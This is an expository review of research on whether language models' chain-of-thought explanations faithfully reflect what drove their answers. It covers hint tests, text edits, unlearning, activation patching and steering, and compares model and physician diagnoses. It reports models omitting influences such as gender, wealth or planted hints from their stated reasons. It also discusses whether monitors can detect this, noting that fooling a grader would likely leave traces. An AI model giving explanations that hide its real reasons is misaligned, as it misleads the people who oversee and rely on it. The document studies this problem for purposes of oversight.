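| **Faithfulness** | **0.72** | | **−0.34** | |

GPT-3.5 got a good score although it almost never cited wealth, which had the second-largest effect on its answers. GPT-4o got a bad score because it never cited the men's wealth, which strongly affected its answers, but always cited their activities, which had almost no effect. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and attributed this to the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues think safety training had taught it to avoid comparisons involving wealth. Hiding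 that reason seems less harmful than hiding a social bias, which GPT-3.5 did more often across the dataset despite its higher overall score.

On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. These scores aren't directly comparable with the Plymouth GPs' correlations of 0.66 to 0.69, because the GPs rated each cue while the models only mentioned it or didn't. One question was about the best long-term treatment for a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which mattered much less. A doctor might well cite the same two findings, and a benchmark based on the doctor's rationale would then reward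 Claude's explanation for matching it.

A test can also start from the explanation and change the evidence it cites. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image would persuade people of a message, such as "Make coffee at home". They then altered the visual evidence that the model had cited and measured whether its decision changed. Training small models on rationales written by larger ones made their predictions more accurate and their claims about the image better supported. But their decisions became less responsive to the evidence they cited, so learning to write better rationales evidently didn't make the models rely on them more.

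*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Reading a model's explanation helped other models predict how that model would answer a changed version of the case. An explanation can therefore be informative about a model's behaviour even if it leaves out some influences.

### Objections to these tests

Real exam questions rarely include the answer, so a model that sees a planted hint may suspect a test. In the study by Gema and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 showed signs of such suspicion in 14.1% of cases when the user's message stated the preference outright. The researchers excluded these cases from their main results, which barely changed the gap between user messages and tool outputs. Results can also depend on how the hint is presented. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed one type of hint 60% of the time and another 0% of the time, but METR found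 that such results were sensitive to presentation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. No short text can list everything that affected an answer, so a missing hint may just be one of many details left out. If so, they reason, generating more explanations should eventually produce one that mentions it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma-3-4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For two other models the chance stayed below 50%, and generating more explanations hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual markings.

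The argument about incompleteness is reasonable, but the 90% is less reassuring than it looks. If each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

and someone who reads a single explanation will still miss the hint 87% of the time. Whether an omission is trivial also depends on what the reader needs to know. A model that leaves out the word "blue" may be saving space, but leaving out the hospital marker would hide a serious flaw.

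Edits can change more than the researchers intend. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word might shift the model's attention to another part of the input, so that the word isn't the reason for the new answer. They think this is rare but didn't test it. Matton and colleagues' method works less well when concepts occur together. If a patient's notes mention both a fever and a high temperature reading, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both will seem unimportant.

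Finally, a test covers only the features that someone thought to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues partly automated the search for features to test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). A language model reads 30 cases, such as loan applications, and lists features that might affect the decision. The system then creates pairs of applications that differ in one feature. It reports a feature that shifts decisions if the tested model cites it in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions. This design also deals with chance, because random changes in decisions should go equally often in both directions.

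The search covered seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It rediscovered known influences such as gender and race, and found others that earlier researchers hadn't looked for, such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Given two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other, without citing religion in either. Most of these effects are small, and the method still depends on a language model's guesses about what could matter, so it might miss an influence as unexpected as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

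### Can an unfaithful explanation still be informative?

METR argues that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from low disclosure rates. It recommends treating a chain-of-thought as a scratchpad for tasks that are too hard for the model to do in one step. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its chain-of-thought to mention the hint. But if the model needs the scratchpad to work out what a hint means, that working should be visible.

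To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR gave the clues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, along with mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten without a clue. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. METR then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. Only three of these runs plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue in the text.

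That standard is lenient. In an example METR made up, the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. The explanation passes because it includes all the steps from the clue, even though it gives a false source for them.

METR also gave each problem and the model's reasoning to OpenAI's o3, without the clue, and asked whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which the models often failed to mention. But the runs without a clue used problems that the model could sometimes solve, so o3 may have been responding partly to the problems' difficulty. METR had also pushed the models hard to use the clues, and it thinks the odd texts that resulted probably made detection easier.

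The argument is convincing for behaviour that takes planning, such as writing code to fool a grader. METR doesn't extend it to simple influences, such as the effect of an applicant's race or sex on how a model reads a résumé. Gema and colleagues' results fit that limit. When GPT-5.6-Luna judged whether a model had tailored its answer to the user's preference, its AUC was only 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the chain-of-thought to the final answer raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message and had no clear effect when it came from a tool. The imagined X-ray model's reliance on the hospital marker is also a simple influence, so its chain-of-thought might well contain no trace of it.

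### Rerunning the same case

Explanations from people and from models can both leave out a factor that influenced the answer or include one that made little difference.

Models have a great advantage over people as test subjects, because researchers can run a model again on exactly the same case with no memory of its first answer. A doctor who judges a patient twice may remember her first answer and be swayed by it, as people were in the choice-blindness experiments. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job and explain its choice. None of the explanations cited gender, but the model picked candidate B, a woman, in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked candidate B, now a man, only 30% of the time.

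If these percentages are accurate, gender made the difference in at least 44 of the 74 runs, because at most 30 would have had the same outcome after the swap. In the stocking experiment, researchers could show an influence only across a group of people, but here they can show it for a single case. They still can't tell which explanations left out the deciding factor, but they know far more about this decision than anyone can learn about a doctor's diagnosis of one patient. A model's explanation is therefore easier to check for faithfulness than the expert rationale that a benchmark compares it with.

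## Interventions on the reasoning text and inside the model

In a counterfactual test, researchers change the question without examining what happens between the question and the answer. They can also perform a causal intervention, in which they change the model's reasoning text or internal state and observe the effect on the answer. They cannot do this with a human expert such as a radiologist. A causal intervention tests more directly whether the stated reasons produced the answer, although the results are often harder to interpret than they first appear.

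### Editing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four edits that later researchers have often copied. Suppose a model has to say how many legs three dogs and two birds have in total. It writes "Three dogs have 12 legs. Two birds have 4 legs. That makes 16." The edits would work like this:

| Edit | What the model now has in front of it | If the answer depends on the stated reasons, it should |
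|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Three dogs have 12 legs. | often change |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Three dogs have 15 legs. | often change |
| Replace the text with dots | ... | often change |
| Reword the text | A trio of dogs has a dozen legs. | stay the same |

How closely answers followed the reasoning text varied a lot between tasks. They followed it most closely on AQuA and LogiQA, which are sets of algebra and logic problems. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on the text for these problems because they couldn't do them well without writing out the steps. But across all the tasks, this reliance wasn't strongly related to how much the chain-of-thought improved accuracy, so researchers can't tell whether an answer depends on the text just by checking whether writing it improves accuracy.

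These experiments also cover only reasoning that a model writes down, and a model can work through some steps without writing them out.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Suppose a researcher inserts the mistake about the dogs and the model still answers 16. The reasoning text may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have corrected the mistake or recomputed the total from the question. The result shows that the model can reach 16 without the original text, but not whether it used that text the first time.

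This is a serious problem for the imagined X-ray model. If researchers delete the mention of the shadow from its reasoning text and it still answers "pneumonia", it could be relying on the hospital marker or looking at the shadow in the image again, so the test can't distinguish the two possibilities it was meant to separate.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, provide some evidence that models often have an answer available before they write anything. They estimated how strongly three small models favoured an answer without written reasoning. When Mistral-7B already strongly favoured one answer to a common-sense question, its reasoning was shorter and more likely to support that answer. These are only correlations, and easy questions could produce both a strong preference and a short text. Still, writing out the reasoning slightly lowered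 Mistral-7B's accuracy on these questions, from 71% to 69%, whereas it raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on AQuA from 24% to 53%.

A changed answer can also be misleading. A model is rarely trained on reasoning that stops mid-sentence or consists of three dots, so it may change its answer because the input is unusual.

### Making a model forget a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to close off the second route by removing a step's content from the model itself. They split each chain-of-thought into sentences and, for one sentence at a time, adjusted the model until it was less likely to produce that sentence's main words. They then asked the question again and had the model answer without writing any reasoning. If forgetting any single sentence changed the answer, they counted the chain-of-thought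 as faithful.

They tested four small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Making a model forget a step changed its answer in 22% to 71% of cases, while inserting a mistake into the text changed it in 16% to 65%. Forgetting changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It didn't seem to do much general damage, since the models kept about 95% or more of their answers to other questions from the same sets.

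Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an answer can stay the same for three reasons: the adjustment may have failed to remove the right knowledge, the model may have had several good routes to the answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. However, their test shows only that the model draws on the same knowledge when it answers directly, not that writing the sentence made any difference. They also had to leave out every question on which the model gave different answers with and without a chain-of-thought, and the text probably matters most on those questions.

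They then asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer in a sample of 100 cases. The correlation between these ratings and the effect of forgetting the step was only 0.15, rising to 0.27 when they excluded steps whose removal had made the model more confident. The raters were judging something close to validity, and a step can be a good reason for an answer even if the model's answer doesn't depend on it. A benchmark that rewards steps that look important to people is therefore likely to miss many of the steps the model relies on.

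Zaman and Srivastava argued that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They applied these other tests to texts that had failed a hint test because they omitted a hint that had changed the model's answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could check passed the forgetting test for every task and type of hint. Replacing the text with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. Gemma-3-4B passed the dots test more often and the forgetting test less often. Whether a text is judged faithful can therefore depend on which test researchers choose.

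Zaman and Srivastava also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning text. The method combines the original question, without the hint, with the text the model wrote when the hint was present. If the answer still moves towards the hinted option, the text carried some of the hint's influence. They found that a text can do this without mentioning the hint, just as a model's reasoning might cite a faint shadow without mentioning the hospital marker that led the model to give the shadow more weight.

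### Which sentences change the outcome

Some recent reasoning texts run to more than a hundred sentences, so it is useful to know which ones matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this by letting the model write the rest of its reasoning many times. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence $T$ in its place. They kept the replacements that differed in meaning and compared the final answers:

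$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

As in the test by Matton and colleagues, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A sentence gets a high score if the model tends to reach different answers without it.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each 6 corresponds to four binary digits except the first, which is written as 110 without a leading zero. The model's early reasoning led toward 20, the result of counting four digits for every 6, and its chance of finishing with the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of success then rose sharply, and it calculated that the number is 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits.

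An older method, which makes the model answer right after a given sentence, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Across the 20 texts in the study, calculations seemed to matter most with this method. But when the researchers let the model continue, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts.

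The main results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and ten mathematics problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so its answers could easily be right or wrong. They acknowledge that a sentence will look unimportant if the model would have reached the same answer another way.

Even so, the binary example shows that step recall could describe this kind of reasoning poorly. A mathematician would probably just write that the leading zero doesn't count. The sentence where the model decided to try a conversion rescued its solution, but it would match nothing in her rationale. Step recall would instead credit the model for mentioning the leading zero, which it did only in sentence 66, after it had found the answer and was explaining why its first idea was wrong.

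### When another model reads the rationale

A rationale can also influence its reader, separately from its effect on the model that wrote it. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied systems in which a model writes an answer and a rationale, and a second model call checks them. For each of 400 questions that require combining several facts, they gave the checker the same evidence and proposed answer and changed only the rationale.

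Including the original rationale changed the accuracy of the final answers by no more than one percentage point. But false rationales clearly affected whether the checker considered the answer supported. When the instructions didn't mention the rationale's accuracy, planted errors changed this verdict in 10% to 22% of cases, compared with 0% to 2.5% for harmless rewording. When the instructions told the checker to look for such errors, planted errors changed the verdict in 34% to 55% of cases. The final answer changed less often, in 2% to 30% of cases.

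The checker was often right to object, since the rationale was now false. In other cases it accepted a corrupted rationale. Reviewers who hadn't seen the checker's verdict looked at ten of these rationales and rejected or were unsure about nine. The researchers had selected cases likely to show problems, so this isn't an overall error rate, but it is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use a language model as the judge.

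None of this tests whether a rationale is faithful to the model that wrote it. A rationale could have a large effect on the checker even if it had nothing to do with how that model reached its answer.

### Copying an internal state from one run to another

As a language model processes a text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in many successive layers. In activation patching, researchers copy some of these numbers from one run into another. A small example uses two unfinished sentences:

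- **Run A:** "The capital of the state containing Oakland is", which the model completes with "Sacramento".
- **Run B:** "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin".

The researchers save the activations from one place in run A. They then start run B, overwrite the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and let the model finish. If run B now ends in "Sacramento", the saved activations carried information that decides the answer. If it still ends in "Austin", either the saved activations didn't carry that information or the model also had it elsewhere.

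The effect can be partial, so researchers often calculate how much of the difference between the runs the copy transfers:

$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_B}{P_A - P_B}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of "Sacramento" in that run. With invented values of 0.91 in run A, 0.01 in run B and 0.73 in run B after the copy, the share is (0.73 − 0.01)/(0.91 − 0.01), or 80%.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a closely related experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified groups of internal features, patterns of activity that tend to accompany a recognizable concept. In the sentence about Dallas, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated the features for California that they had found in the sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Identifying the state was therefore a step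 towards the model's answer, although the model also had a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. This shows that a second route to an answer can exist inside the model, as well as around its written reasoning.

### A correct explanation of the wrong calculation

The same study includes what may be the clearest example of an explanation that agrees with an expert but is still unfaithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95.

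When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. A teacher would write the same steps, so the explanation would get a perfect score for step recall. It is also a valid argument for a correct answer, but it is mostly wrong as a report of what the model did. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found that it used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1.

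Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to add by a separate process that didn't have to resemble those explanations. If they are right, we should expect the model's explanation to agree with people's whatever method it uses to add.

The evidence for the two routes is fairly good. In another task, the model had to give the publication year of a journal volume, which it could get by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding. The researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as one would expect if it used that feature to get the last digit.

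However, the model wrote its explanation of 36 + 59 after it had answered. If it had written out the columns first, it could have read the carried 1 from its own text, and the same explanation might have been accurate. In a similar case from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, features for the square root of 64 were active inside Claude when it wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64. But when Claude claimed to calculate the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of the calculation.

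### Internal steps that look like a doctor's

Looking inside a model can also support an expert's account. Lindsey and colleagues described to a model a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

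Features for preeclampsia were active before the model had written the word. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead of vision. Loss of appetite would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem, the main alternative diagnosis. A doctor would probably give possible preeclampsia as the reason for asking about the patient's vision, and the preeclampsia features were at least part of what produced the model's answer. This is good evidence that an expert's rationale sometimes describes a model's reasoning correctly, although the researchers chose a textbook case.

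In a less clear case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It explained that chest pain would raise concern about a serious heart condition and change how urgently he needed care. Features for blocked blood flow to the heart were active, but the symptoms in the description influenced them only weakly. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was really comparing the possible diagnoses. A cardiologist who read only the two explanations couldn't tell that the model's internal activity supports one much better than the other.

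### Pushing the verdict and getting new reasons

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, used steering, a cruder intervention that pushes a model's activations in a fixed direction. They recorded Qwen2.5-14B's activations while it judged 175 statements on controversial topics, and found a direction that separated the statements it supported from those it opposed. Pushing the activations along this direction also changed its verdicts on factual questions.

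Steering the model also changed its reasoning. The researchers had the model reason before answering and steered it towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically. The model wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes first. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes".

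The second example is more worrying for reviewers of rationales, because both arguments can use true facts. When Lu and colleagues had the model evaluate controversial statements at length, they still classed 67% of its arguments as sound under the strongest push towards opposition, and 37% under the strongest push towards support. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with such an argument, even though the researchers had chosen its conclusion in advance.

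But this push was artificial, so the experiment doesn't establish how often a model reaches a verdict first and generates reasons for it afterwards. It also doesn't show that the stated reasons had no effect on the answer, because the push may have changed the reasoning text, which may then have changed the answer.

### Limits of looking inside

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of how the model worked for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. Even then, they traced the steps in a simplified stand-in that leaves out some of what the model does. Anthropic adds that researchers need a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Failing to find a step, such as the cosine calculation, is therefore weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

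Interventions can also put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself. When the researchers replaced Texas with something that wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. If an intervention has to be very strong to work, the result may reflect the intervention more than the model's usual method.

It can also be hard to say what a successful intervention has changed. Suppose copying activations from the Oakland run into the Dallas run produces "Sacramento". The activations might represent California, or they might only make the model write "Sacramento". Researchers could distinguish between these interpretations by copying the same activations into a run that asks for the state's largest city. An answer of "Los Angeles" would rule out the second interpretation. Others might still fit, and each needs its own test.

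Even the account of 36 + 59 leaves some room for this, because someone could argue that the rough estimate does the job of the carried 1 by getting the tens digit right. That is a defensible description of what the estimate achieves, but the model's explanation is still inaccurate. Someone who relied on the explanation would expect a separate step for the carried digit and would wrongly predict what happens when researchers interfere with the estimate.

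### Giving a model its reasons

These problems would be easier to deal with if researchers knew a model's reasons from the start. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made this possible by training preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing between flats, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed the models the weights.

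They then followed much the same steps as studies of human self-insight. The models made new choices, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each feature. The table compares the stated and fitted weights:

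| Correlation between stated and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The models' own preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The models' own preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

"Practice" was further training on the correct weights for some of the characters. For the trained-in preferences, Plunkett and colleagues tested the models on characters whose weights hadn't appeared in that practice. The models couldn't have inferred the random weights from common sense, because the original models, which lacked the trained-in preferences, gave reports that correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models also couldn't have looked back at their choices, because they reported the weights in separate conversations.

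After practice, the correlations were close to the 0.80 that Plunkett and colleagues cite as the best result for people, from the research by Morris and colleagues. The comparison is loose. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the features from all 100 decisions. A good correlation also demands less here than it might seem. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that knew only whether each one was positive or negative, and nothing about its size, would get

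$$\mathrm{corr}(w, \operatorname{sign} w) = \frac{\mathrm{E}|w|}{\mathrm{SD}(w)} = \frac{50}{57.7} \approx 0.87$$

The models may have known more than the directions, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

The gain from practice is the most encouraging result, because the models were learning to match their own weights and not a person's explanation. The gain also extended to preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled through training. This is harder to interpret, because a model's untrained choice of cereal for a character probably follows common sense, and another model might guess it equally well. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting. The training that instilled the preferences may also have given the models a tendency to describe themselves correctly, and reasons that a model acquires in ordinary training may not come with that tendency.

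### Testing the faithfulness tests

If researchers know why a model gave an answer, they can also check whether tests of faithfulness work. Zaman and Srivastava did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), using pairs of models altered to give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they altered one model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second.

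A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The researchers calculated how often each of seven tests did so, and guessing would be right half the time. Five of the tests apply to chains-of-thought, and these are their results on three of the four tasks:

| Test | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Several steps: Qwen | Several steps: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
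| Cut the text short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Reword it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Compare which input words influenced the answer and the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

No test beat guessing for both models on every task. Replacing the text with dots did very well for Qwen on simple facts but much worse than guessing for Gemma on the same questions. Rewording was the most reliable, but its advantage was small. On questions that required several reasoning steps, which are closest to how people want to use these tests, no result was significantly better than guessing.

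The other two tests, one of which inserts words into the question as Atanasova and colleagues did, scored between 0 and 0.08, mostly because of the scoring method. These tests can give only a few possible scores, so the two explanations in a pair usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. For the same reason, the test with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.01 for Qwen on simple facts when the researchers used a yes-or-no version of it.

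The altered models aren't perfect references either. In the main experiments, the researchers changed the models' "knowledge" by adding text to the prompt, which may not work like a fact learned in training. They also wrote the explanations themselves so that each would match the intended reason. On the fourth task, about analogies, the alteration seems to have failed, because the models usually assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one. When the researchers changed Qwen's parameters instead of its prompt, the tests scored lower overall but followed a similar pattern. Some of the poor results may therefore come from the altered models rather than the tests, so they don't show that faithfulness can't be measured.

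Zaman and Srivastava didn't include agreement with an expert among their tests, but we can work out how it would do on the questions about simple facts. An expert's rationale would be that Rihanna is a singer, so the answer is "yes". If "she is a researcher" looks slightly more like this than "she is a lawyer" does, the score would favour "researcher" for both models, because it depends only on the two texts. That choice is right for one model and wrong for the other, so across both models, agreement with the expert could never be right more than half the time, however good the expert's rationale was.

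## Outcomes and proof checking as standards when models surpass experts

A reference standard has to be better than what it is used to judge, and models now beat physicians on some tests of diagnosis. When a model is right and the expert is wrong, the expert's rationale is a poor standard for the model's reasoning. Other ways of checking a model don't require an expert's rationale. Later events can sometimes show whether the model or the expert was right, and in mathematics a computer program can check an argument step by step.

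### Models and physicians on the same cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. A single language model plays five roles in the system, one of which is to look for evidence against the diagnosis the others favour. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36% for physicians who could consult references.

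One patient kept falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5, used without the five roles, ordered a series of tests for nerve problems and diagnosed a mixture of causes. MAI-DxO identified the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

These were simulations based on past cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they didn't show what would happen to patients. The physicians' score also depends on their working conditions. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 physicians in an earlier version of the study scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. All of them were generalists, so a hospital team with specialists might well do better than 36%.

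Scoring can matter as much as working conditions. In April 2026, also in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on questions about managing patients, against 34% for physicians. The blogger allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the rubric mostly rewarded long lists. One question about unexplained weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for wrong or unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food. The physicians' scores also came from an earlier publication, which used different graders.

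This is the weakness of step recall again, and the objection seems right about the 89%. It has much less force against the study's emergency-room experiment, in which o1 and two physicians diagnosed the same 76 real patients. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, reports that the two doctors who scored the diagnoses didn't know which came from the model. The figures below count only cases in which the correct diagnosis came first on the list, so a longer list wouldn't have helped:

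| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

allenlimd stresses that the model's lead over the better physician had almost disappeared by admission. That lead was 62 cases against 60, which is too small to show that the model was better, but 76 patients are also too few to show that the two were equally good.

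### What a disagreement means at 83% and 36%

Suppose MAI-DxO and one of the physicians in Microsoft's study give different diagnoses for the same patient. To estimate who is right, assume that their errors are independent, so that the model is right 83% of the time whether or not the physician is. The possibilities are then:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 0.83 × 0.36 ≈ 0.299 | 0.83 × 0.64 ≈ 0.531 |
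| **Model wrong** | 0.17 × 0.36 ≈ 0.061 | 0.17 × 0.64 ≈ 0.109 |

Assume also that when both are wrong, they never pick the same wrong disease. They then disagree in every case except those where both are right, and

$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{0.531}{0.531 + 0.061 + 0.109} \approx 0.76$$

The physician is right in about 9% of disagreements, and neither is right in about 16%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

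The model's and the physician's errors probably aren't independent, since a rare disease with misleading symptoms is hard for both. At one extreme, the model solves every case that the physician solves, so the model is right in 73% of disagreements, the physician is right in none, and both are wrong in 27%. At the other extreme, the physician solves every case that the model misses, so the model is right in 79% of disagreements and the physician in 21%. Assuming independence therefore has little effect on the model's share but a large effect on the physician's.

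The assumption about wrong answers matters more when the two agree. If they never choose the same wrong disease, as assumed, every shared diagnosis is correct. But if they choose the same wrong disease in half the cases that both get wrong, about 15% of their shared diagnoses are wrong.

The result also can't be applied to ordinary patients. With the emergency-room figures at admission, 81.6% for the model and 78.9% for the better physician, the same calculation gives a model that is right in 48% of disagreements, while the physician is right in 41% and neither is right in 11%. A hospital that overruled this physician whenever the model disagreed would gain very little.

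All of this concerns answers and applies only partly to rationales. A physician who misses scurvy has argued for the wrong disease, so her rationale as a whole can't serve as the reference, but some of its steps may still be sound. For instance, she may have correctly ruled out a stroke, and a model that never considered one could learn from that step. The percentages also don't apply to rationales taken from case reports, because their authors usually know the final diagnosis.

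### Right answers for bad reasons

Wu and colleagues cite *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), which found that GPT-4 gave correct diagnoses for incorrect reasons in up to a third of cases. This can happen through luck, through two mistakes that cancel out, or through a bad method that works on the cases at hand, as with the hospital marker.

More cases help with luck. Suppose a good method gives the right answer 90% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time. A single right answer favours the good method by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Nine right answers out of ten favour it by

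$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.6^9 \times 0.4} \approx 9.6$$

to 1. But more cases from the same hospitals wouldn't expose a model that relies on the marker. Researchers need cases in which the good method and the bad one give different answers, such as X-rays from a new hospital. Outcomes are therefore a much better test of reasoning when somebody has chosen the cases with a particular bad method in mind.

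### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians can test an argument directly because they can spell out every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs and includes a program that checks them.

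To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$. Then $a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)$, which is even. Lean accepts the step from $2m + 2n$ to $2(m + n)$ because it follows from a rule of arithmetic already in its library. If someone writes $2mn$ instead of $2(m + n)$, Lean rejects the proof, no matter how confident the author sounds.

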